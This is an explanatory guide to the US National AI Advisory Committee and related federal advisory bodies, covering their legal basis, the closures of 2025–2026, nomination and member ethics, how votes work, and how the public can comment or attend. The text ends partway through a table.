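# Serving on and Engaging the US National AI Advisory Committee and Similar Bodies

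## What the committees are and which were active in late 2026

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US President on artificial intelligence. Congress required it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the Department of Commerce appointed the first members in April 2022. The federal government has usually had about a thousand such committees, on subjects from vaccines to the marketing of table grapes. Most members are volunteers who keep their regular jobs. They meet a few times a year and vote on findings or recommendations, which the President or the agency they advise may accept or ignore.

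In late 2026 NAIAC still existed in law but showed no outward sign of work. Its last known meeting took place in January 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that administers the committee, was still accepting nominations in November 2026 but had no meetings scheduled. Anyone who wants to seek a seat, send a comment or offer a briefing therefore also needs to know which other bodies are active.

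### What the law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs these committees. It applies when the President or an agency sets up or uses a group for advice and the group includes people from outside the government. The Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* says the law is meant to ensure that the public knows about the groups' meetings and has a chance to take part. Without such a law, an agency could meet privately with companies of its choosing and present their views as expert advice.

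Every committee needs a charter, the filed document that sets its duties, size, support and duration. Keith Rizzardi, a law professor who once chaired such a panel, explained to Bloomberg Law in *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* that the membership must have expertise in the subject and a balance of viewpoints. The agency must announce meetings in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. The minimum notice is 15 days, according to The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump’s Executive Order*. Meetings are open unless a specific legal exemption applies, and the public can inspect the committee's papers, subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

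Each committee also has a Designated Federal Officer (DFO), a government employee who attends every session. Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, the DFO calls or approves all of NAIAC's meetings, so the members cannot meet on their own. The DFO also approves the agendas and may adjourn a meeting in the public interest.

A notice in the Federal Register (2026), for example, announced a two-day meeting in June 2026 of the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), which advises NIST on its policies, budget and programs. The notice named the DFO and opened most of the meeting to the public, with about half an hour for comments. NIST closed two hours of the first morning to discuss its budgets and organization, under an exemption for information whose early release would frustrate an agency's plans. NIST published the notice on June 5, less than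 the usual 15 days before the meeting began on June 16. Visitors had to register by June 8, so someone who checked the Federal Register once a week could easily have missed the deadline.

### Statutory and discretionary committees

Congress requires statutory committees by law, so an agency cannot abolish them on its own. An agency or the President can choose to create a discretionary committee and can also end it. Under FACA, a committee lapses after two years by default unless the government renews it. These rules determined which committees survived in 2025.

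On February 19, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14217, "Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy". It named several advisory committees for closure and told senior officials to find others that were unnecessary. The National Science Foundation closed 12 committees that April and kept only the five that statute requires, according to *Agencies Closing Science Advisory Committees* (McKenzie, 2025). The Secretary of Commerce ended 14 discretionary committees on February 28, 2025. Four more Commerce committees, three of them presidential, expired on September 30 when the President did not renew them.

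Counts of committee closures across government vary depending on what they include. Bloomberg Law, working from a federal database, found that the administration had eliminated about 160 committees by the autumn of 2025, almost a third of them against the recommendation of the agencies that oversaw them. Since 1997, the government had closed an average of 39 committees a year and created 47; in 2025 the administration created six. In July 2026, NPR (2026) reported that more than 100 committees had been terminated or suspended. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, an NPR story from the next month, cited a count in *Nature* of more than 100 closures among science-focused committees alone, and a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, of 150 at science agencies in 2025. The White House told NPR that the closed committees were "redundant, unnecessary,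 or ineffective" but did not explain individual cases.

Two of the closed panels dealt with AI. The Department of Homeland Security ended its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in March 2025, along with several other discretionary bodies, citing the executive order. The board already had no members by then, because the acting secretary had ended every membership on the department's advisory committees on January 20, Inauguration Day, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

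The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, closed a 20-member committee on responsible government use of AI that had begun work only in about October 2024. Its members learned of the closure by email on February 25, 2025. The Fulcrum describes the committee as statutory, but it was probably discretionary, because the agency's acting administrator terminated it based on the executive order, which is how discretionary committees are closed.

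Statutory status keeps the committee in existence but does not keep particular people on it or make anyone call a meeting. Bloomberg Law found more than 580 committees created by Congress, many of which agencies could not disband. It also found numerous committees that had stopped meeting or had no members left.

In April 2026, the administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board by email, as Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation*. The board, which dates from 1950, approves major research awards as well as giving advice. Its members served staggered six-year terms and were finishing a report on the state of US science. The White House responded that the powers Congress gave the board might need updating.

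Some emptied committees later get new members. Homeland Security removed everyone from its general advisory council in January 2025, then appointed a new group that included one of the removed members, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that conservative presidents have often staffed such boards with sympathetic experts as a counterweight to career officials, so he found the scale of the closures puzzling. If he is right, an idle committee may return with different members and a different outlook.

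### NAIAC's mandate and means

Section 5104 of the 2020 Act, now in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish NAIAC in consultation with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and four other Cabinet members. The committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal AI research.

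The law lists 13 subjects for its advice. Seven concern the running of the National AI Initiative itself, such as the balance of its funding and whether its strategic plan is working. The other six range more widely:

- US competitiveness in AI
- the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence"
- the workforce, including people whom automation displaces
- cooperation with allies on research, standards and regulation
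- accountability and legal rights
- opportunities for different regions of the country

Few questions in AI policy fall outside that list. The reference to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability) gives the committee an explicit mandate to advise on the most advanced systems.

The law also requires a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement (NAIAC-LE), whose subjects include bias, facial recognition and data security. Under the charter, NAIAC-LE must send its advice through the full committee rather than directly to the President, so it cannot issue formal advice while the full committee is idle.

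The first 27 members came from public nominations. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI as chair, James Manyika of Google as vice chair, and others from universities, civil society, the AFL-CIO labor federation and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The committee first met on May 4, 2022 and set up five working groups, according to MeriTalk's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*.

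The charter allows between 9 and 35 members. It estimates NIST's yearly operating cost at $750,000, which covers travel, meetings and contractors, plus staff time equal to two full-time employees. Some panels have spent much less. An Agriculture Department committee on fruit and vegetables, which the administration closed in 2025, citing cost, spent $81,000 in its last year. But two full-time employees is a small staff for a committee with 13 subjects, so unpaid members must do much of the research and drafting.

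### NAIAC's present state

The current charter dates from September 13, 2024 and runs for four years, so it remains in force until September 2028 unless ended or renewed earlier. Congress exempted NAIAC from FACA's two-year expiry. The charter calls for at least two meetings a year.

NAIAC's last meeting with a public record was a one-hour video session on January 28, 2025. The *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee DRAFT Agenda* (2025) listed one substantive item, a report advising the incoming Trump administration. Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) confirms that the members voted for it. Any later meeting would have required a public notice, even if NIST had closed the session, and no such notice is known. The committee therefore appears not to have met for nearly two years.

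NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, the committee's official page, was last updated on July 22, 2026. It lists no scheduled meetings or members' names, and NIST asks people who want the membership list to write to it. The terms of office suggest that the list may be short. Members generally serve three years, so the terms of the 27 people appointed in April 2022 would have expired in April 2025 unless the Secretary reappointed them. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024) reported that the department added four members in September 2024 for three-year terms, which would end in September 2027: Aneesh Chopra, Christopher Howard, Angie Cooper and Beth Cobert. If there have been no reappointments or unannounced additions, those four, who also serve at the Secretary's discretion, are the only members whose terms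 have not expired. The charter requires at least nine. Anyone considering a nomination may want to ask NIST for the current list first.

It is harder to establish whether the committee has missed a report. The law called for a first report within a year of January 1, 2021, which was impossible because the committee had no members until April 2022. The law then requires a report to the President and ten congressional committees at least every three years. NAIAC (2024) counted two annual reports by May 2024, but NAIAC (2025) classed the second as a non-decisional document, which makes no formal recommendation. If only the first-year report of 2023 met the requirement, the next was due in 2026. The January 2025 report may also count, although the committee's members wrote it for a new administration. If it does, the next is due by January 2028.

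None of this abolished NAIAC, and the statute that established it is intact. A NIST spokesperson told McKenzie in March 2025 that Executive Order 14217 did not apply to NIST and that none of its committees had ended. The Department of Commerce marks closed committees as "terminated" in its list, and NAIAC was not marked that way in September 2026.

Reviving NAIAC would therefore be simple. The Secretary of Commerce need only appoint members, and the DFO can then call a meeting under the existing charter. Restoring a closed discretionary committee would take longer, because a president would have to go through FACA's process for creating one. NIST has updated the description of NAIAC's work, and members may now be asked for advice on topics in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. But there is no sign that the White House wants advice from this committee, and through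 2026 it turned to others.

### Comparable bodies

The most prominent committee is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (White House, 2026) traces the current council to Executive Order 14177, which Trump signed in January 2025. The council is discretionary, and presidents have usually remade it to suit themselves. In March 2026, Trump named the first 13 of up to 24 members. Almost all are current or former chief executives of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) notes that the physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist, whereas eight of the 15 people who served on the council in Trump's first term came from universities. The White House promised further appointments, but the current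 roster offers little encouragement to academics and people from nonprofits.

The Energy Department's Office of Science Advisory Committee is more technical. The department named the committee's 21 members on February 3, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026) highlighted three with AI backgrounds, from NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

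NIST has two other committees whose work involves AI. VCAT was briefed on the agency's AI work in March 2026, according to slides from NIST (2026). The briefing covered the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on the security of American AI and tracks competition with China. The Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board advises on the security and privacy of the government's own information systems, so it considers AI only where agencies use it or must defend against it.

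| Body | Whom it advises | How people join | Activity by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIAC | The President and the National AI Initiative Office | Nomination to NIST; the Secretary of Commerce appoints | No known meeting since January 2025; none scheduled |
| PCAST | The President | The President appoints | Due to write a report on AI risk; meeting dates unconfirmed |
| Office of Science Advisory Committee | The Energy Department | The department appoints | Members in place since February 2026; meetings unconfirmed |
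| VCAT | NIST | Nomination to NIST | Met in June 2026 |
| Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board | NIST and the White House budget office | Nomination to NIST | On Commerce's list with no "terminated" mark; meetings unconfirmed |

Two newer bodies sound similar but probably offer outside experts less. Congress required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 and have it meet quarterly. According to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee is meant to develop policy and assess risks for the department, which is closer to staff work than to outside advice. A White House memorandum of June 2026 proposed an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, according to Digital Watch's *US unveils new strategy to accelerate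 AI adoption in national security*. The reserve is still only a proposal, but it could become an opening for specialists.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, which he has ordered the executive branch to call "Super Intelligence." The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day term that ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that its four leaders are federal officials. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael.

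No public account of the task force describes a seat for an outside expert, but the group plans to consult outsiders. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force agreed at its first meeting to commission a report from PCAST on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, said that he would first seek views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and that the group would stay in close touch with the AI companies.

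The chairs do more than consult the companies. On December 3, the chairs and AI company leaders agreed to set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding safety accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

FACA probably does not cover the task force. The law exempts groups made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, and everyone publicly named as a leader is a federal official. Regular meetings with company executives would not necessarily change that. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the federal appeals court in Washington held that outsiders who took part did not count as members unless they had a vote or a veto over the group's decisions. A court might treat a working group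 in which executives and officials settle terms together differently, but no court has ruled on the Super Intelligence Force. For now, its charter does not have the legal role of a FACA charter, and the public has no right under FACA to attend its meetings, comment at them or read its papers. An outside expert without company backing would do best to approach PCAST's members and staff while they prepare the risk report.

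## Getting a seat and serving as a member

### The nomination

Anyone may nominate a candidate for NAIAC, and candidates may nominate themselves. There is no deadline, because NIST takes nominations all year and considers them as vacancies arise. The application goes to NIST by email. NIST asks for:

- a letter that names the candidate's "field of eminence" and states whether the candidate seeks a place on NAIAC, NAIAC-LE or both
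- a full CV or résumé
- confirmation that the candidate knows about the nomination, unless it is a self-nomination
- letters of recommendation, if there are any

NIST's *Request for Nominations for Members* (2025), the formal notice behind these instructions, lists items that someone working only from the web page could easily leave out. The letter should state that the candidate acknowledges the responsibilities of serving and will take part actively and in good faith. The application should also mention any past federal jobs or service on federal advisory boards.

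Registered federal lobbyists may not serve on NIST's committees "in an individual capacity." That wording seems to allow a lobbyist to serve as an organization's representative.

The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members. For its semiconductor committee, NIST says that the agency's director recommends candidates, who are then reviewed against the charter and the plan for a balanced membership. NAIAC's process is probably similar, so a strong candidate may lose out because the committee already has several people with the same background. It makes sense for the letter to name the gap the candidate would fill.

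Under the charter, the Secretary must also consider recommendations from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientific societies, and the defense and law enforcement communities. A letter from one of those sources is optional but may therefore be worth getting. In an emailed call for nominations, NIST named three topics from the AI Action Plan that members might advise on: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Candidates who work on any of these should say so.

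### Who has been chosen

Seats can stay vacant even while nominations are open. The department has announced 31 appointments, 27 in 2022 and four in September 2024. In between, the committee shrank from 26 members in the Year 1 report, NAIAC (2023), to 24 in a February 2024 roll call and 23 in a May 2024 list. Everyone on the later lists was also on the first, so the Secretary apparently filled no vacancies for at least 16 months, even though the charter allows 35 members.

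The May 2024 list, in NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), gives each member's employer:

| Type of employer | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 11 | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Credo AI |
| Universities | 6 | Stanford, Cornell, Ohio State |
| Nonprofits | 4 | EqualAI, Data & Society |
| Trade associations | 1 | BSA, which represents software companies |
| Unions | 1 | AFL-CIO |

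Nearly all of these people were senior. The academics were full professors or deans, and most of the others were founders, chief executives or vice presidents. The clearest exception was Haniyeh Mahmoudian, whose title at the software company DataRobot was Global AI Ethicist.

The four members added in September 2024 had more experience in management and government than in AI research, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Aneesh Chopra, chief strategy officer of the company Arcadia, had been the first US Chief Technology Officer. Beth Cobert, a former president of the Markle Foundation, had been acting head of the government's personnel office. Christopher Howard was chief operating officer of Arizona State University, and Angie Cooper was an executive at the nonprofit Heartland Forward who had worked on public policy for Walmart.

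An early-career applicant has little chance of a seat because the charter requires members to be "eminent in their fields," and the appointments have followed that standard. Applying takes only a letter and a CV, but working for a member is a more realistic way to take part in the committee's work. In its Year 1 report, the committee thanked Christie Lawrence and Isaac Cui, who had written a Stanford paper with committee member Daniel Ho. The report used their paper to show that 13 of 23 large agencies known to use AI had not published the required inventory of those uses. NIST may also appoint outside experts to help with a specific question, though they cannot vote or join the deliberations.

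### Whether the panel leaned towards industry

Companies and their trade association held 12 of the 23 seats in May 2024, enough to form a quorum without any other members. The worry is that people whose employers sell AI will steer advice away from rules that would cost those employers money. They can do this by leaving some subjects off the agenda, without having to vote anything down.

The law calls for members from companies, who know things that officials do not. Hilary Babcock, who served on a federal committee on hospital infections, told Michigan Public that officials know the research literature but do not work in hospitals, so they may not see what it takes to put a guideline into practice. Officials who write rules for AI systems they have never built face the same problem.

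NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that in February 2024, every company member who voted supported a recommendation that police agencies disclose more of the commercial AI products they use. This is weak evidence that industry members would act against their employers' interests, because the recommendation placed duties on agencies, not on AI companies.

The label "industry" also covers people with quite different views. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the company Vera, joined members from a union, a university and a nonprofit in asking the committee to put rights ahead of corporate concerns.

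### Special Government Employees and representatives

Most outside experts on federal committees serve in one of two capacities. The NAIAC charter provides for both, and the DFO tells each member which one applies. Federal employees can also serve, under the ordinary rules for government staff.

| | Special Government Employee (SGE) | Representative member |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for appointment | Personal expertise and experience | To speak for a specific interest |
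| Whose view the member gives | The member's own | That of the group or industry |
| Financial disclosure | OGE Form 450, every year | The charter requires none |
| Ethics training | Required | The charter requires none |
| Conflict-of-interest law | Applies | Generally does not apply |

Form 450 is a confidential report of a member's financial interests that ethics officials use to look for conflicts. Outsiders usually learn of a conflict only when a member recuses, or steps aside from a matter.

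Federal law generally bars SGEs from official work on a specific matter that would affect their own finances or their employer's. Under a partial exemption, committee members may advise on general policy that affects their employer in the same way as similar companies. The exemption does not cover stock in the employer, although a separate one allows small holdings. People at AI companies who receive much of their pay in shares should therefore raise this with an ethics official before accepting a seat.

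### Terms, costs and hours

Members usually serve three-year terms, but the Secretary may appoint some for one or two years to stagger the terms. After two consecutive terms, a member must wait a year before serving again. The Secretary can remove a member at any time. Service is unpaid, but the government may cover travel and pay a daily allowance.

Members can still speak publicly, but if they mention their membership in a personal statement, they must add that the views are their own. The charter also requires them to say that they do not speak for any of 13 listed bodies and officials, from the committee itself to the President. A shorter disclaimer seems to be enough in conversation. At a public event in April 2023, the chair, Miriam Vogel, told the audience that the members on stage were there in their own capacity, according to a transcript from the think tank Brookings (2023).

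No NAIAC member is known to have published a count of the hours they served, but the committee's records give some idea of the workload. In the first year, each member sat on two of the five working groups. In the second, the committee held public sessions nearly every month, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024). The session on February 22, 2024 lasted more than six and a half hours and included 13 outside speakers.

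NIST gives clearer expectations for two of its other boards. The Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board usually meets four times a year for two or three days, and NIST wants members to spend at least two more days on research and drafting between meetings. That comes to roughly 16 to 20 days a year. The overseers of the Baldrige award, a national prize for well-run organizations, usually meet twice a year, with seven days of work between meetings.

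A reasonable guess is that an active NAIAC member spent three weeks on committee work in its busy second year, and working group leaders probably spent more. Members with staff have an advantage, since one whose employer lends a researcher can draft far more than one who works alone. The Year 1 report thanks 35 people for their support, including several from NIST.

### How a text becomes official advice

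A committee document usually starts in a working group, a small set of members who choose a topic, hear from experts and write a draft. The full committee then debates the draft in public and votes on it. NIST posts some drafts before the meeting. For example, the January 2025 agenda linked to the report up for a vote.

The February 2024 session shows the later steps. The NAIAC-LE subcommittee brought three recommendations, which it had already approved unanimously, to make federal law enforcement's use of AI more transparent. Two would narrow exceptions to the inventories in which federal agencies list their uses of AI, and the third would require law enforcement agencies to publish policies on their use of high-risk AI. Farhang Heydari, a subcommittee member, presented each one, and members of both bodies questioned it and proposed changes. The chair then called a vote, and staff recorded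 each member's answer by name.

| Recommendation | Approve | Approve with edits | Recused | Absent or no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the exception for common commercial products | 7 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Narrow the exception for sensitive law enforcement uses | 0 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| Require public policies on the use of high-risk AI | 0 | 15 | 0 | 8 |

No one voted against any of the three texts. Most members chose "approve with edits," which let the committee adopt a text before its wording was final. This saves a meeting, but members must trust whoever makes the changes.

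The charter sets the quorum at a simple majority of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter. If the committee has an even number of members, half is enough. A committee of 23 therefore needs 12 members, and a committee of 26 needs 13. If two of the 23 have to step aside because of conflicts, 11 of the remaining 21 are enough.

The minutes describe decisions by majority vote. If that means a majority of those voting, seven people could adopt advice on behalf of a committee of 23. In practice the margins were wider, and at least 15 members voted on each of the three recommendations.

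The reports that Congress requires go to the President and Congress through the Secretary of Commerce, which can take a while. The Year 1 report was dated May 2023 but was announced on June 22, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023).

Only some of the committee's publications are formal advice. An archive list, NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), separates 19 reports containing recommendations from 14 non-decisional documents. In October 2023, a working group published a non-decisional paper on a "rights-respecting" way to apply NIST's guide to managing AI risks, but a committee recommendation with almost the same title is formal advice. The labels are not always intuitive. NIST lists the Year 1 report as non-decisional, although it proposed 24 actions and Nextgov described it as the first report that Congress had required.

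### Why a subcommittee cannot advise the President

Subcommittees must send their advice through NAIAC, which keeps agencies from getting around FACA. A subcommittee can be small, and it need not have the balanced membership the law requires of the full committee. If it could advise the President directly, a few like-minded people could give official advice without wider debate.

The rule also affects which body a candidate should choose. At the February 2024 session, NAIAC-LE members explained and defended their work, but only NAIAC members voted. Someone who wants a vote on the final text therefore needs a seat on NAIAC, though a specialist in policing might still prefer the subcommittee, where members write the first draft.

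### How members can disagree

Members can change a text most easily before the vote. In the debate on public policies for high-risk AI, O'Sullivan proposed three additions about how agencies collect, keep and share data, and the subcommittee agreed to include them. She also asked whether agencies should have to tell criminal defendants when AI had helped build the case against them. The subcommittee left that for possible later work.

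Members can also put their disagreement on the record. The Year 1 report presented the full committee's consensus but noted that it did not necessarily reflect each member's complete opinion. Four members used the report's section for individual perspectives to make a joint statement: O'Sullivan, Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, the law professor Frank Pasquale and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO.

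Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Member Perspective*, welcomed many of the recommendations but argued that the committee needed a foundation in rights. Their model was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office had published in October 2022. They called the report's mention of the Blueprint "insufficient." They wanted Congress to pass privacy legislation and the committee to look more closely at low-wage workers whom algorithms hire, monitor and fire. They also asked for much more public deliberation, so that people could see where the members disagreed.

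Some of what the four signatories asked for soon happened. By October 2023 the committee had set up a working group on rights-respecting AI and made a recommendation on the subject. It also began meeting in public far more often. The joint statement may have helped, but NAIAC attributed the busier schedule to changes in AI and the needs of federal policy. The four signed the statement and still supported the report's other proposals, so a member can object to part of a text without resigning.

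### How service goes wrong

A conflict of interest can keep members out of decisions on the subjects they know best. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself from the vote on commercial products, and Ayanna Howard of Ohio State recused herself from the vote on sensitive police uses. The minutes don't record why. An expert who consults for several AI companies, or owns stock in them, might have to recuse themselves so often that the seat would hardly be worthwhile.

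The search for consensus can also weaken a text. The recommendation on sensitive police uses originally called for "external review" when an agency withheld information. Members changed this to "oversight" to make clear that government officials would do the reviewing. Members also narrowed the recommendation on public policies, so that agencies would publish a policy only if the AI tool also belonged in their public inventory. This resolved a contradiction that David Danks, a member from the University of California, San Diego, had pointed out, but it left the public with less information. Members who want a bold document may find such changes frustrating.

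Members can be dismissed without warning, as members of the National Science Board were in April 2026. A committee can also be shut down before it starts work. In 2025, Netia McCray, who runs an education nonprofit and has long COVID, joined a federal advisory committee on the disease. Its 14 members included doctors who specialize in the condition. A few months later, before the committee had held a meeting, she received an email ending it "effective immediately," Michigan Public reported.

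NAIAC's last known meeting was about four months after its newest members were appointed. Before accepting a seat, a candidate should ask NIST whether the next meeting has been scheduled.

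## Taking part without a seat

People without a seat can still reach a federal advisory committee, and most ways to do so are free. Members write and vote on the advice, so an outsider's best chance of influencing it is to give them a fact or phrase they can use while drafting. NAIAC is now idle, but its records from 2023 and 2024 show how this works. VCAT, which advises NIST, still takes comments in a similar way.

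| Route | Who can use it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | Anyone | Time to write; the comment becomes public |
| Attending a meeting | Anyone who registers in time | Nothing online; travel if the meeting is in person only |
| Invited briefing | Experts whom the members choose | Preparation and a few hours at the meeting |
| Non-voting subject matter expert | People whom NIST appoints | Depends on the task |
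| NIST AI Consortium | Organizations only | Staff time and a technical contribution, under a signed agreement |

### How to write a comment

NAIAC's meeting of February 22, 2024 makes a good example because the notice, minutes and comments are all public. The steps were:

1. Find the notice. NIST published it in the Federal Register on February 2, which left 18 days to write a comment. NIST also had an email list for NAIAC news.
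2. Check whether the members have asked for anything. In the Federal Register notice, NAIAC's workforce group asked how AI was affecting workers' jobs and careers. It also wanted new ideas for supporting them, including gaps in the data that someone should fill.
3. Read the agenda and any drafts. The agenda may change in the last week, so it is worth checking twice.
4. Tie the comment to one of the committee's duties. The charter lists them, and a comment on job losses can cite the duty to advise on the workforce.
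5. Propose wording. "NIST should publish a test of how well speech recognition works for people who stutter" is easier to adopt than a general call for accessibility, because it names who should act and what they should produce.
6. Meet the deadline. Comments had to arrive by email by 5 p.m. on February 20, with the subject line given in the notice.
7. Leave out confidential material. NIST makes every comment public and rejects any that come with a request for secrecy. It also warns against including personal information, such as other people's names.

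Drafts can be hard to get. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington research group that often writes to NAIAC, complained that the public could not see the proposed recommendations around the February 2023 meeting and called this a violation of FACA. Access seems to have improved, since CAIDP's page links to a final draft of the Year 1 report for the April 2023 meeting. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Agenda* (2024) gave public notice that members would debate draft findings and recommendations that October. If a draft is not online, readers can ask the DFO, whose contact details are in the notice.

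NIST set aside about ten minutes of the February 2024 meeting to read comments aloud, first come, first served. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) summarize three written comments in one sentence each. One came from HeardAI, a research project on voice technology for people who stutter. It asked for inclusive design, research funding and testing standards, in that order, but the minutes mention only inclusive design. Commenters should put their main request first and keep it to a sentence.

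Two other comments arrived after the deadline. A company executive's email came 18 minutes into the meeting, and one from the Center for AI and Digital Policy came six minutes after it ended. NIST added both to the public record, but the second came too late for members to use at the meeting. Timing matters less for comments that aren't about a particular meeting. According to a December 2024 Federal Register notice, the public could write to NAIAC at any time.

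### Attending and speaking in 2026

NAIAC made it easy to watch its meetings. According to NIST's *Steaming Now* (2023), viewers could follow the December 2023 session without registering and could send in questions. In February 2024, the chair read out comments from the online chat and invited people in the room to speak. The minutes record one participant's question about skilled AI workers from Latin America moving to China.

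VCAT lets members of the public address it directly. NIST's Federal Register notice, *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology* (2026), announced an online meeting planned for February 11 and 12, 2026, a month in advance. It set aside half an hour for public comments, at about three minutes per speaker, and said that the committee would not take questions. People had to request the instructions for joining by January 28 and a speaking slot by February 3, so someone who noted only the later date might have been given a slot but been unable to join.

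The partly closed June 2026 meeting was harder to attend. VCAT's members could join by Zoom, but the public could attend the open sessions only in person, in Rockville, Maryland. Visitors who were not US citizens had to send extra information. Registration and requests to speak were both due three days after the Federal Register notice came out. Anyone who missed that deadline or could not travel could still send a written statement, for which the notice gave no deadline.

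Few people seem to read these notices (the June one had 135 page views by July 10), so there may be little competition for speaking slots. Because VCAT advises only NIST, comments should ask for something the agency can do, such as developing a test or funding a team. The best time to comment may be early in the year, because the February agenda included work on the findings and recommendations of VCAT's annual report.

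### How many people comment

NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments*, a log of written submissions, lists 12 comments for the committee's second through tenth meetings and two not tied to a meeting. Three of those nine meetings drew no comments, although for the September 29, 2023 meeting the log includes only comments received by September 21. Most of the comments came from organizations, including civil rights, copyright and engineering groups.

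Some of the 12 comments were not from ordinary members of the public. One commenter worked at NIST. Two others, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Francesca Rossi of IBM, are listed under the date of a NAIAC hearing on AI risks. They were probably invited speakers, since the committee's paper about that hearing cites work by both.

The log is also incomplete. NIST last updated it on January 9, 2024, after 12 meetings, so it omits the comments from February 2024. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025) lists 22 meetings by September 2024. The log also omits a statement that the Center for AI and Digital Policy says it sent on October 28, 2022.

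Even so, NAIAC received very few comments compared with the more than 10,000 responses to the White House's 2025 request for ideas on the AI Action Plan. NAIAC's members could have read every comment they received, though that does not mean they acted on any of them. The White House probably drew more responses because officials were writing the President's own policy, while NAIAC could only offer advice.

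### An uninvited comment and an invited briefing

Two attempts to inform NAIAC about AI safety, less than five months apart, left very different traces in its publications.

On October 18, 2023, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, sent the committee a comment by its executive director, Thomas Larsen. Larsen (2023), in *NAIAC Public Comment*, warned of a significant chance that AI systems would threaten national security within three to ten years. He was worried both about people using AI to build weapons and about AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend. He proposed:

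- a registry of advanced AI chips, recording their location, owner and use
- a federal office to license the most advanced AI systems, with the power to pause dangerous projects in an emergency
- international agreement not to develop smarter-than-human AI until there are adequate ways to make it safe

The comment did not mention that the law requires NAIAC to advise on progress toward artificial general intelligence, although this was a strong reason for the committee to take up the subject. The group pointed out the requirement when it later posted the comment online.

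The comment was dated the day of the deadline. The Federal Register notice allowed about ten minutes for reading comments at the next day's meeting, where working groups were due to report their findings and the committee was to identify recommendations. Members had probably done most of their drafting by then.

NAIAC published two documents on the subject that month. NAIAC's *STATEMENT* (2023), which is two sentences long and gives no reasons, says that arguments about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) should not detract from work on AI's existing risks or crowd out its opportunities.

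NAIAC's *FINDINGS* (2023) treated future risks more seriously. It covered bioweapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act unpredictably, while noting that experts disagreed about whether such risks were catastrophic. It also reported experts' suggestions, including licenses for some AI systems, "kill switches" and secure hardware.

Larsen's comment also included licensing and hardware controls, but the findings describe a hearing held on August 3, 11 weeks before he wrote. There is no evidence that either document was a response to him. Both are dated only "October 2023," and no public minutes of the October 19 meeting are known. NIST asks people who want missing minutes to email the committee's staff. NIST classes both documents as non-decisional, so neither was formal advice.

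The second attempt was a public briefing on March 5, 2024, when 15 experts were due to speak on two online panels. Speakers on the agenda (NAIAC, 2024) included researchers from universities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, staff from nonprofits, the journalist Julia Angwin and the first US National Cyber Director, Chris Inglis. In May, NAIAC published a paper with three findings and two recommendations. The committee thanked all 15 experts and cited a statement by each.

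| Finding | Experts whose statements the committee cited |
|---|---|
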